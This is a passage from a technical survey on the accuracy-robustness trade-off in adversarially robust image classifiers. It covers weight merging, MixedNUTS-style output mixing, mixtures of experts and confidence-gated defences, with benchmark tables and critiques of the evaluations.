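Li and Xu used an attack budget of only 1/255, a quarter of the one Rebuffi and colleagues used, so the two sets of robust accuracies are not comparable. Li and Xu also trained with a one-step attack. At λ = 0.9, accuracy is almost 17 points lower under a five-step attack than under a one-step attack, a surprisingly large gap for such a small budget. The network may have partly overfitted to the one-step attack, and AutoAttack could lower the measured accuracy further.

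TORA-ViT has 111.2 million parameters and needs 26.0 billion operations per image, compared with 88.1 million and 17.6 billion when only a new output layer is trained. Training took 19.8 GPU hours instead of 15.6. The mode tokens add far less to the network, but they require training the whole network on attacked images.

### When weights can be averaged

An operator can balance two modes by averaging their parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues tried this with the two tokens and with two separately trained networks, one standard and one robust. Each table cell gives clean and robust accuracy.

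| Share of clean token or standard network | Two tokens | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.25% / 52.19% | 76.88% / 56.19% |
| 0.1 | 78.63% / 51.73% | 28.72% / 8.56% |
| 0.3 | 79.74% / 48.88% | 0.21% / 0.00% |
| 0.4 | 80.50% / 44.91% | 0.16% / 0.00% |
| 0.5 | 81.49% / 33.01% | 0.14% / 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 83.05% / 2.16% | 1.72% / 0.09% |
| 1 | 83.76% / 0.02% | 82.64% / 0.00% |

Averaging the tokens gives a gradual trade-off, although most of the robustness disappears between shares of 0.4 and 0.7. Averaging the separate networks in equal parts gives 0.14% clean accuracy, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

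A tiny example shows why. Suppose a network has two hidden units and computes

u₁ · max(0, v₁x) + u₂ · max(0, v₂x).

With v = (1, −1) and u = (1, −1), the network always outputs x. Swapping the two units gives v = (−1, 1) and u = (−1, 1) without changing the output. But averaging the weights of these two networks gives v = (0, 0) and u = (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Separately trained networks can learn similar features in different units, and averaging them then combines unrelated weights.

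The two tokens avoid this problem because all the other weights are shared, so each number in one token has the same role as its counterpart in the other. The tokens themselves differ, with a cosine similarity of only 0.14. Averaging whole networks can also work if they start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to them.

Merging two networks by averaging their weights works better when the weights are close, because a network's output changes almost linearly over small changes in its weights. If both networks are near a common point, the merged network's output is nearly the average of their outputs. The error grows with the square of their distance from that point. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) used this argument to bound how much merging can increase a network's sensitivity to single training examples.

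### Training two networks and merging them

Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generalist*, keep the networks close by merging them repeatedly during training. The result is one network with a fixed balance, so a different balance needs a new training run. The method maintains three sets of weights, for a clean learner, a robust learner and a merged network:

1. Update the clean learner on a batch of ordinary images and the robust learner on attacked versions of the same images.
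2. Move the merged weights slightly towards a weighted average of the two learners: new merged weights = 0.999 × old merged weights + 0.001 × average.
3. After a warm-up period, replace both learners' weights with the merged weights every few epochs, then let them specialise again.

Each update moves the merged network only a thousandth of the remaining distance to its target, but 1,000 updates towards a fixed target would cover 63% of the original distance. In the 2025 version, the warm-up takes 75 of the 120 epochs, and resets then follow every five epochs. Resetting every epoch gave the learners too little time to specialise, while resetting every seven epochs slightly reduced performance.

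The separate learners can use different optimisers and learning rates, which a single combined loss does not allow. Wang and Wang also proved that lower errors in the learners tighten a bound on the merged network's error, but the proof assumes a loss that is convex in the weights. If that held, averaging two good networks would always produce another good one, which the ImageNet experiment contradicts.

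The 2025 paper reports these clean and AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.32% / 44.37% | 87.32% / 46.11% | 57.74% / 25.64% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88% / 40.32% | 87.20% / 49.81% | 61.47% / 21.63% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 87.72% / 43.14% | 89.65% / 44.73% | 65.30% / 21.38% |
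| Generalist | 89.09% / 46.07% | 91.03% / 52.91% | 66.66% / 26.86% |

Generalist beats all three baselines in every column, but part of the gain probably comes from averaging its weights over time, which the baselines apparently don't do. On a similar small network, the weight-averaged adversarial training in Wang and Liu's comparison has 5.6 points less clean accuracy than Generalist but 3.8 points more robust accuracy. On the larger network, Generalist does about as well as weight-averaged AR-AT, with one point more clean accuracy and 1.1 points less robust accuracy.

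The gains on ImageNet are smaller. A ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 64.02% to 65.48%, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 34.96% to 35.88%. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of epochs for this experiment, so longer training may explain some of the improvement unless they also doubled it for the baseline.

Ten-step adversarial training takes 11 passes per image, and the clean learner adds one more, so computation increases by only about 9%. Training requires storing three sets of weights, but the final network is no larger than usual.

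Generalist++ can also add a third learner for attacks with a limited Euclidean norm. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, this raised robust accuracy against those attacks from 58.95% to 63.44%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2.3 points.

### Who sets the switch

In OAT, FLOAT and the two-token transformer, the operator chooses the setting, and the network does not detect attacks. In clean mode, the two-token transformer has 0.02% robust accuracy, and it never has 83.76% clean and 52.19% robust accuracy at the same time. Yet when Rebuffi and colleagues compare loss weights, they pair the clean accuracy of one mode with the robust accuracy of the other. With 10% of the loss on clean images, this gives 82.38% clean and 56.09% robust accuracy. No single setting achieves both figures, and pairing them makes robustness appear to reduce clean accuracy very little.

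Switching modes on a timetable works less well than leaving an equal mixture of the two tokens on permanently. If the operator used each mode half the time and attacks came at random times, the two-token network would average 81.0% clean and 26.1% robust accuracy, compared with 81.49% and 33.01% for the mixture. An attacker who could tell which mode was on would wait for clean mode before attacking.

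If the balance is fixed permanently, the break-even formula still applies. Among the mixtures Rebuffi and colleagues tested, the pure clean token has the highest average accuracy only if attackers alter fewer than about 6% of inputs. If attackers alter 10%, a clean share of 0.4 is best.

A manual switch is useful when the operator has information about the input that the network lacks. A company could use clean mode for pictures from its own sealed cameras and robust mode for pictures uploaded by the public. It should then measure accuracy separately for each group, in the mode that handles it. If attackers could also tamper with the camera pictures, clean mode would leave those pictures unprotected.

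## Mixing the outputs of an accurate and a robust model

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks produced a classifier no better than guessing, because corresponding weights had unrelated roles. Outputs are easier to combine because both networks give a probability for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". These probabilities can be averaged for any two classifiers with the same classes. Averaging them needs no further training, but both networks have to run on every image.

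Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, define the mixed classifier as

mₖ(x) = (1 − α) · gₖ(x) + α · hₖ(x).

Here gₖ(x) and hₖ(x) are the probabilities that the standard model and the robust model assign to class k for image x. The mixing weight α is the weight on the robust model's output, and the prediction is the class with the highest mₖ. An earlier version used a nearest-neighbour classifier as the robust model, but such classifiers have only about 35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

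### How much the standard model can change

An attacker can usually make a standard model almost certain of a wrong answer. The mixture still gives the right one if the robust model favours it strongly enough. Suppose the robust model predicts class y, and for every image x′ within the attack budget its probability for y exceeds its probability for any other class by at least (1 − α)/α. For any other class k,

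m_y(x′) − mₖ(x′) = (1 − α) · [g_y(x′) − gₖ(x′)] + α · [h_y(x′) − hₖ(x′)].

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the standard model's bracket is at least −1. The robust model's bracket is at least (1 − α)/α by assumption. The whole difference is therefore at least

−(1 − α) + α · (1 − α)/α = 0,

and no other class can overtake y.

A margin can't exceed 1, so the condition (1 − α)/α ≤ 1 requires α to be at least one half. Below that, a standard model that is certain of a wrong class wins even if the robust model is certain of the right one. The required margin falls quickly as α rises:

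| Mixing weight α | Margin the robust model needs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |

Suppose the robust model has weight α = 0.6 and the standard model is certain of class B. If the robust model assigns a probability of 0.8 to A and 0.1 to B, the mixture assigns 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 to B, so it predicts A. If the robust model instead assigns 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, the mixture assigns 0.30 to A and 0.58 to B, so it predicts B.

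The second outcome is bad if the image is an attacked picture of an A, because the attack has succeeded, but good if it is a clean picture of a B, because the standard model has corrected the robust model's mistake. The mixture treats both cases alike, so it improves the trade-off only if the robust model's margins are usually larger on attacked images it classifies correctly than on clean images it misclassifies.

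The argument also explains why Bai and colleagues mix probabilities rather than the raw scores that networks compute first. The standard model can contribute at most 1 − α to any class's probability, but its raw scores have no upper limit, so an attacker could make them outweigh the robust model's. In experiments with two ResNet-18s, mixing probabilities also gave the better trade-off. A fixed weight worked better than three rules that adjusted it according to the size of the models' gradients.

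### What the proof certifies

The robust model needs the required margin at every permitted change to the image, not only at the original image. Confirming this takes a proven limit on how fast the model's probabilities can change. If Lₖ is the most that the probability of class k can change per unit of attack budget, called its Lipschitz constant, the mixture's prediction is certain to stay the same for any change up to

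min over k ≠ y of [h_y(x) − hₖ(x) − (1 − α)/α] / (L_y + Lₖ).

Suppose each probability can change by at most 0.02 for every 1/255 of budget, so a margin can shrink by at most 0.04. An image with a margin of 0.9 is then safe up to 22.5/255 with the robust model alone. With α = 0.7, the margin must stay above 0.43, which reduces the guarantee to about 11.8/255. This guarantee covers only the robust model's prediction, so it does not protect images that the robust model misclassifies and the standard model corrects.

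Adversarial training does not provide a proven limit of this kind. The smallest margin found by attacking the network is only an estimate, because a stronger attack might find a smaller one. Randomised smoothing provides a proven limit by averaging a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the image. More noise gives larger guarantees but lower clean accuracy.

Bai and colleagues mixed smoothed CIFAR-10 models with a standard model of 97.25% clean accuracy. They compared each mixture with a single smoothed model that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy. Under the general formula above, the mixture certified more images against large changes and fewer against small ones. Under a tighter formula specific to smoothing, the single model could certify more images. Reducing the noise was therefore at least as good a way to regain clean accuracy as mixing. This is probably because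 mixing needs large margins, and smoothed models often give correct answers with small ones.

### Mixing as a threshold

The rule becomes simpler if the standard model's outputs are all-or-nothing, with a probability of 1 for its chosen class b and 0 for the rest. Let a be the robust model's chosen class. If a and b are the same, the mixture agrees with both models. If they differ, the mixture predicts a only when α · hₐ > (1 − α) + α · h_b, or equivalently

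hₐ − h_b > (1 − α)/α.

The mixture cannot predict a third class, because the standard model assigns it zero and the robust model assigns it no more than a. The robust model's confidence therefore acts as a gate: the mixture predicts the standard model's class unless the robust model scores its own class higher than the standard model's by more than the threshold.

The gap in this rule is between the robust model's top class and the class the standard model chooses, so it can be larger than the robust model's margin, which compares its top two classes. Suppose the robust model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the standard model chooses C, and α is 0.75, which gives a threshold of 0.33. The margin is 0.1, but the gap between A and C is 0.4, which exceeds the threshold, so the mixture predicts A. Using the margin alone is therefore safe when estimating robustness, but it can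 overstate how many mistakes on clean inputs the standard model will correct.

### Why the robust model's confidence is useful

Bai and colleagues measured margins for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The mean margin was 0.768 (median 0.933) on images the model classified correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, and 0.434 (median 0.378) on clean images it misclassified. With α = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.67, more than half of the correct answers under attack would remain correct whatever the standard model predicted, and the standard model could correct more than half of the clean mistakes.

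As α rose past one half, robust accuracy climbed quickly from near zero to over 30%, about two thirds of the robust model's own figure, while clean accuracy fell much more slowly. However, these measurements used PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which turned out in later tests to be unusually weak against mixed models.

A standard model's confidence is much less helpful, because its margins are often close to 1 on adversarial images it misclassifies. These margins can even be larger than those on clean images it classifies correctly.

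### Widening the gap with MixedNUTS

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, found that robust models with different architectures and training methods are all more confident when right than when wrong, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their method exaggerates this difference without retraining either network. It makes the standard model's outputs all-or-nothing, then transforms the robust model's raw scores before they become probabilities:

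1. Shift and scale the scores for each image so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add an offset c, which is negative in practice, and apply GELU. This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero.
3. Raise the size of each result to the power p, keep its sign, and multiply by a scale s.

On CIFAR-100, the method uses c = −2.14, p = 3.57, s = 0.612 and α = 0.986, so the robust model gets almost all the weight and the threshold is only 0.014. Suppose that after step 1 the top two scores are 5.0 and 2.0 for one image and 3.2 and 3.0 for another, and that all the other scores are low enough to end up near zero. The leads are 3.0 and 0.2, a ratio of 15 to 1. After the transformation they are about 25.9 and 0.27, a ratio of 97 to 1. Multiplying all the scores by a constant, the usual way to adjust confidence, would leave the ratio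 at 15 to 1.

The robust model now gives the clear winner a probability of almost 1, so the mixture predicts that class. For the other image, the probabilities of the 100 classes are nearly equal and the margin is about 0.004. The mixture therefore predicts whichever class the standard model predicts, even though that model's share is only 1.4%.

A grid search sets the four numbers:

1. Collect the robust model's scores on clean images that it misclassifies.
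2. Attack the robust model with a version of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest margin. Keep the scores for images that it still classifies correctly.
3. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, transform both sets of scores. Set the threshold so that a chosen share of the attacked images, usually 98.5%, have margins above it. This also fixes α.
4. Choose the combination that leaves the fewest clean mistakes above the threshold, where the standard model might be unable to correct them.

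With 1,000 images, the attack took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet on one GPU. The search took less than ten seconds on a laptop. An operator who wants a different balance can change the 98.5% target and repeat only the search. Replacing the standard model requires no new search, because the method uses only that model's predicted class.

Bai and colleagues compared variants on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images. A plain mixture had 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy, while the full method had 82.8% and 41.6%. With clean accuracy held at 82.8%, making the standard model's outputs all-or-nothing raised robust accuracy only from 41.3% to 41.6%, a difference of three images. Replacing GELU with a simpler function, or leaving it out, had almost no effect on the search's objective, though leaving it out required a much larger exponent p. Most of the benefit therefore seems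 to come from raising the scores to a power.

### Results on three datasets

For each dataset, Bai and colleagues combined the most robust model on the leaderboard at the time with a strong standard model. They tested the mixtures with a version of AutoAttack adapted to the method.

| Dataset | Standard model, clean | Robust model, clean / robust | MixedNUTS, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
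| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. By the break-even formula, this improves average accuracy unless attackers alter more than 90% of inputs. The break-even point is about 59% for CIFAR-10 and 71% for ImageNet. MixedNUTS closes roughly half of the clean accuracy gap between the accurate and robust models on CIFAR-100 and a little over a third on the other datasets, and mixing is most valuable when robust training has left a large gap.

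On CIFAR-10, the newer single network from Huang and colleagues could be the robust half of a new mixture, but its clean accuracy is only 3.4 points below the standard model's in the table. If mixing closed the same share of that gap as before, clean accuracy would rise by about 1.2 points.

Part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from data. The standard models had been pretrained on large outside collections of photographs, while the robust CIFAR models had used only images generated from the CIFAR training sets. This is a practical advantage of mixing, since pretrained standard models are easy to obtain, but it also means the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining two models.

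The search also slightly missed its robustness target on every dataset. The target was to keep 98.5% of the robust model's accuracy under attack on the CIFAR datasets and 99% on ImageNet, but the mixtures kept between 98.0% and 98.2%. One reason is that the search attacks the robust model before the transformation, so it can miss attacks that do more damage to the transformed model. When Bai and colleagues attacked the transformed CIFAR-100 model directly and repeated the calculation, the share of clean mistakes above the threshold rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, so the true trade-off is less favourable than the search estimates.

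The researchers tuned the settings on 1,000 of the test images. With only four settings to tune, this did not inflate the CIFAR results, which were about the same or slightly better on the remaining images. On ImageNet, the mixture had 82.60% clean and 60.80% robust accuracy on the tuning images, compared with 81.20% and 57.93% on the rest. Chance could account for much of that difference, but the lower figures are safer to quote.

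### Cost and assumptions

MixedNUTS needs roughly twice the memory of a single model. The extra computation depends on the size of the standard model:

| Dataset | Robust model alone | MixedNUTS | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 121.0 billion operations per image | 151.0 billion | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.6 billion | 107.6 billion | 39% |
| ImageNet | 68.1 billion | 136.9 billion | 101% |

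On CIFAR-100, a larger robust network would probably not match the gain in clean accuracy from mixing for the same computation. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 has 2.6 points more clean accuracy and 3.9 points more robust accuracy than their much smaller WideResNet-28-10. On ImageNet, mixing doubles the computation for a gain of 2.6 points in clean accuracy, so a larger or better robust network is a serious alternative.

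The search relies on three assumptions:

- On clean images, the standard model is right whenever the robust model is.
- The transformation does not change the robust model's predicted class. This held almost exactly, with clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 going from 93.27% to 93.25%.
- When the robust model misclassifies a clean image, its margin is unrelated to whether the standard model is right.

The last assumption is doubtful, because an ambiguous image may lower the robust model's margin and also cause the standard model to misclassify it. The search would then count some of the robust model's mistakes as correctable even though the standard model is also wrong. If the assumption fails, the mixture gains less clean accuracy than it could, but the proof about margins still holds. Bai and colleagues suggest counting only the robust model's mistakes on images that the standard model classifies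 correctly, although the settings would then depend on the choice of standard model.

The best standard model to use is the most accurate one available. The best robust model is the one that correctly classifies the most attacked images with the required margin, so a model with slightly lower robust accuracy but larger margins could be a better choice.

### Comparison with TRADES

To compare mixing with varying β in TRADES, Bai and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10s on CIFAR-10 with β at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6, then built mixtures from the β = 0 and β = 6 models. Plain mixing had a better trade-off curve between accuracy and robustness than TRADES, and MixedNUTS had the best.

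This supports mixing, but the TRADES sweep included no settings between 0.3 and 6, and earlier sweeps found many of the most useful operating points between 1 and 5. The comparison also used only 1,000 test images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

To check whether the mixture benefited only from its size, they trained a TRADES network as large as the two models combined. It did no better than the original, probably because they had not adjusted the training settings for the larger network. A mixture of two robust networks would be a better control, since it would use the same total computation without including a model that is accurate but not robust.

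### Outside tests of mixed models

Mixed models lose the least accuracy of the robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard. Bunzel found that the most accurate robust entry trailed the best published standard model by 4.27 points on CIFAR-10, 10.87 on CIFAR-100 and 9.52 on ImageNet. For the average robust entry, the gaps were 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points. Bunzel credits the CIFAR-10 result to MixedNUTS, but the implied clean accuracy of 95.23% matches adaptive smoothing, an earlier method in which a small trained network sets the mixing weight. The CIFAR-100 figure also matches adaptive smoothing, and the ImageNet figure matches MixedNUTS. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS ranks third for robustness, behind two single networks.

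These rankings depend on the attack. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models with 17 attacks. One was a mixed model whose accuracies match those of adaptive smoothing. Its robust accuracy fell by 0.99 points, from 68.06% under AutoAttack to 67.07%, while the other nine lost between 0.07 and 0.18 points. AutoAttack therefore overestimates the robustness of this mixed model more than that of single networks, but not by enough to undermine the case for mixing.

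The choice of loss matters much more. Under PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the same mixed model scored 74.96%, almost seven points above its AutoAttack figure. For the other nine models, the difference was between two and three points. A mixed ImageNet model, with accuracies close to those of MixedNUTS, scored 67.55% under this attack and 58.31% under AutoAttack. But the stronger combination of attacks that Xie and colleagues recommend lowered the AutoAttack figure by only 0.09 points, similar to the drop for the single networks. Comparing a mixture with a single model under ordinary PGD will therefore probably overestimate the mixture's advantage.

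### Mixing two mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts is a network made of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects which ones to use for each input. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined a standard and a robust mixture of experts using the same formula as Bai and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, each of the two networks had four ResNet-18 experts and used one per image.

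They first attacked the experts and the router of a standard network separately. Under PGD, its accuracy was 3.11% when the attack targeted the experts and 54.67% when it targeted the router. Ordinary adversarial training was unstable because an attack could make the router switch to an expert with little robustness. They therefore train the robust model with an added penalty when the router's second-ranked expert gives different predictions for clean and attacked inputs.

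The two models can also be trained together. Each round first updates the robust model on attacked images, then updates both models to improve the mixture's accuracy on clean images. This is meant to enlarge the robust model's margins, which grew by 1% to 14% in all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

The table shows results for α = 0.7, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for TinyImageNet. The last three columns give the whole mixture's accuracy under AutoAttack when the attack targets the mixture itself, only its robust model or only its standard model.

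| Dataset and training | Clean | Whole mixture | Robust half | Standard half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, separate | 89.81% | 33.64% | 34.20% | 14.34% |
| CIFAR-10, joint | 92.29% | 54.55% | 51.13% | 45.55% |
| TinyImageNet, separate | 80.74% | 51.27% | 56.25% | 26.88% |
| TinyImageNet, joint | 84.91% | 52.91% | 60.98% | 28.82% |

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy under attacks on the whole mixture as robust accuracy, but an attacker can choose the most effective target. Robust accuracy after joint training is therefore at most 45.55% on CIFAR-10 and 28.82% on TinyImageNet. An attack on the whole mixture should be at least as effective as an attack on only half of it. It is much less effective, which is a sign of gradient masking, possibly because the router's choice of a single expert blocks useful gradients. Zhang and colleagues tested the robust network alone with a smoothed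 router, which avoids this problem, but did not report the same test for the mixture.

PGD also overstated the robustness of the separately trained CIFAR-10 pair, whose accuracy was 67.81% under a 50-step PGD attack but 33.64% under AutoAttack. The robust model may also be poorly suited to mixing, because a penalty on disagreement can reduce a network's confidence, and when the robust model is less confident, the standard model determines the output more often. Joint training seems to help with this on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the most damaging attack rose by 31 points and clean accuracy by 2.5. On TinyImageNet the corresponding gains were 1.9 and 4.2 points.

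Even at 45.55%, the jointly trained mixture would be competitive with small networks trained without generated images, such as Generalist's ResNet-18, which has 89.09% clean and 46.07% robust accuracy. However, an attack on the whole mixture that gets past the router could lower the figure further. The mixture has no advantage over a stronger training recipe, since TRADES with a million generated images reached 92.46% clean and 62.32% robust accuracy with a single WideResNet-28-10.

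## Switching defences on when the model is uncertain

A mixture runs its robust half on every input. An operator can instead use a standard model alone for most inputs and switch on a defence only when a warning sign appears. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, in *Closing the Gap* (2024), used low confidence as the warning sign. Their gate has a single threshold τ between 0 and 1:

- If the undefended model's confidence is at least τ, use its prediction.
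- If its confidence is below τ, apply a defence to the input and predict again.

At τ = 0 the defence never runs, and at τ = 1 it runs on every input. The three defences tested need no training. One adds random noise to the image, one enlarges a random crop of it, and one compresses it as a JPEG. All three disturb an attacker's fine adjustments but also harm ordinary images. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every input lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 82%.

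### Why label-only attacks pass through low confidence

The gate targets decision-based attacks, in which the attacker can submit images but sees only the predicted label. Without gradients or scores, the attacker has to find the decision boundary by trial and error:

1. Start from an image that the model already puts in another class, such as a picture of a bird.
2. Blend it with the original cat picture, and keep halving the interval to find the blend at which the label changes.
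3. Try small changes around that point to learn which way the boundary runs.
4. Use this to find a misclassified image closer to the original, and repeat.

In one such search, the probabilities of "cat" and "bird" went from 0.977 and 0.002 to 0.690 and 0.201, then 0.571 and 0.311, and reached 0.440 and 0.441 at the boundary. The two classes always have equal probabilities at the boundary, so neither can be above one half. The proof in the full version of *Closing the Gap* (2023) assumes that the probabilities follow S-shaped curves, but they only need to change continuously for the two to be equal there.

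With τ above one half, the search therefore has to enter the region where the defence is on. Random noise makes the labels there unreliable, so the attacker can no longer locate the boundary exactly. This makes adversarial images harder to find but does not remove them.

### How much clean accuracy the gate can lose

Let s be the share of clean inputs with confidence below τ. The gated system gives the same answer as the undefended model on all other inputs, so clean accuracy can fall by at most s, even if the defence gets every low-confidence input wrong. If the undefended model is right on only a share c of the low-confidence inputs, the limit is s × c. With s = 10% and c = 60%, clean accuracy can fall by at most 6 percentage points.

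Calibration makes the threshold easier to interpret, because a calibrated model is right on about 70% of the inputs to which it gives 70% confidence. Neural networks are usually overconfident, and Zimmer and colleagues correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. If one of two classes has a raw score 4 higher than the other, its probability is 98.2% at T = 1 and 88.1% at T = 2. The scaling doesn't change which class the model predicts. To choose T, they sort predictions into bins by confidence and minimise the average difference between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. An uncalibrated model could use the same gate with a different threshold.

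On CIFAR-10, about 90% of correctly classified test images have a calibrated confidence above 90%. Applying the defence only to images with confidence below 0.9 can therefore lower the model's 95% accuracy by at most a tenth, or 9.5 points. On CIFAR-100, where the model has 60% accuracy, about 80% of correctly classified images have confidence above 50%, so a threshold of 0.5 can lower accuracy by at most 12 points. The actual loss can be much smaller. Cropping every CIFAR-100 image to 18 of its 32 pixels per side lowered clean accuracy to 22%, but cropping only those with confidence below 0.5 lowered it to 55%.

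### Results by attack and dataset

Zimmer and colleagues used two decision-based attacks. PopSkipJump repeats its queries to cope with random answers, so they tested it against noise and cropping. SurFree uses the geometry of the model's decision boundary and expects consistent answers, so they tested it against JPEG compression. The attacker had 20,000 queries per CIFAR image and 40,000 per ImageNet image. The total change to an image could have a Euclidean norm of up to 3 on CIFAR and 21 on ImageNet.

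They measured robust accuracy on only 100 images, all of which the undefended model classifies correctly. Estimating robust accuracy on a whole test set therefore requires multiplying by the undefended model's clean accuracy, for example 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy on the 100 images.

| Dataset, attack and defence | Defence always on | With gate | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
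| CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump, noise | 82% / 71% | 94% / 59% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump, cropping | 67% / 49% | 94% / 45% | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, SurFree, JPEG | 90% / 67% | 91% / 84% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, PopSkipJump, noise | 46% / 46% | 53% / 38% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, PopSkipJump, cropping | 47% / 48% | 52% / 49% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, SurFree, JPEG | 54% / 82% | 57% / 81% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, PopSkipJump, noise | 76% / 91% | 80% / 96% | 0.3 |
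| ImageNet, SurFree, JPEG | 76% / 72% | 80% / 82% | 0.3 |

The gate recovers most of the clean accuracy lost to the defences. The best threshold depends on how often attacks happen. With noise on CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.97 gives 87% clean and 64% robust accuracy, between the two settings in the table. All three settings average about 75% if attackers alter half of all inputs, and 0.8 is the best of the three if they alter fewer.

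The robust accuracies are much less reliable. Each was measured on 100 images, so its standard error is up to five points. SurFree's results on CIFAR-100 also vary far more than chance would explain. At one JPEG setting, robust accuracy was 79%, 47%, 90% and 51% at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The attack probably gets stuck at some settings for reasons unrelated to security, so the largest reported gain, 34 points on CIFAR-10, is weak evidence. On ImageNet, the undefended model already withstood PopSkipJump on 97% of images, so that test is almost no use for judging the gate.

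At 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained model withstood the stronger attack, PopSkipJump, on 83% of images, compared with 43% for gated cropping. Against SurFree, gated cropping did better, with 84% to 76%. These figures overstate the robustness of both defences, because the decision-based attacks evidently missed many adversarial images. The attacks were permitted every change allowed in the usual CIFAR-10 test, since a change of 8/255 at every pixel has a Euclidean norm of only 1.74. The adversarially trained model still classified about 75% of all images correctly under PopSkipJump (83% of 91%), which is more than the best model on the leaderboard manages at 8/255.

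### Confident wrong answers bypass the gate

An attacker with full access to the model does not need to search along the boundary. PGD follows the gradient past it, to an image that the model confidently misclassifies. The gate sees high confidence and leaves the defence off. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, measured mean margins for two CIFAR-10 networks:

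| Model | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Under PGD, right | Under PGD, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Robust | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.768 | 0.635 |

The standard model's mean margin on the images that fool it is 0.998. Confidence is never smaller than the margin, so at most about 1% of these images can have confidence below 0.8, and a gate with that threshold would miss nearly all of them. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would catch at most about a fifth, and would also run the defence on many clean images.

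An attacker without access to the model may still succeed with a transfer attack, which means finding an input that a similar model misclassifies with high confidence and submitting it once, without exploring the boundary. Zimmer and colleagues describe such attacks but did not test the gate against them. An attacker who can see the confidence scores could also steer the search away from the defended region. The gate therefore defends against attackers who learn only from labels, and it should not replace a robust model when others can obtain the weights or a close copy.

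### A gate that reads internal features

MixedNUTS, described in the previous section, uses the robust model's margin to choose between two models. Adaptive smoothing, the method of Bai and colleagues, trains a small network for this purpose. This mixing network takes internal features from both models at two depths and outputs a mixing weight α for each input. Both classifiers stay fixed while the mixing network is trained.

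Bai and colleagues proved that a gate exists that makes the mixture right whenever either model is right, provided that no altered image lies within the attack budget of two images from different classes. The proof sets α to 0 if the standard model is right and to 1 otherwise. This requires knowing the correct label, so the proof does not give a way to build such a gate in practice.

A gate trained only to reduce the mixture's classification loss does not learn when to rely on the standard model, because the robust model rarely fails on the training images. One of the robust models classified 93.01% of its training images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 45.55% of test images. Bai and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which compares α with a target of 0 or 1 that depends on whether and how an attack altered the image. They also add the product of the two losses, so that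 a wrong choice of model counts more on images where it leads to a classification error.

The attacks used in training largely determine which attacks the gate can withstand. The table shows CIFAR-100 results at 8/255 for a standard model with 91.38% clean accuracy and a robust model with 69.17% clean and 36.98% AutoAttack accuracy. The last column uses a version of AutoAttack that is also designed to lower α, which would shift weight to the standard model.

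| Gate trained against | Clean | PGD, no access to gate | PGD, full access | AutoAttack | AutoAttack aimed at gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no access to gate | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| PGD, full access | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

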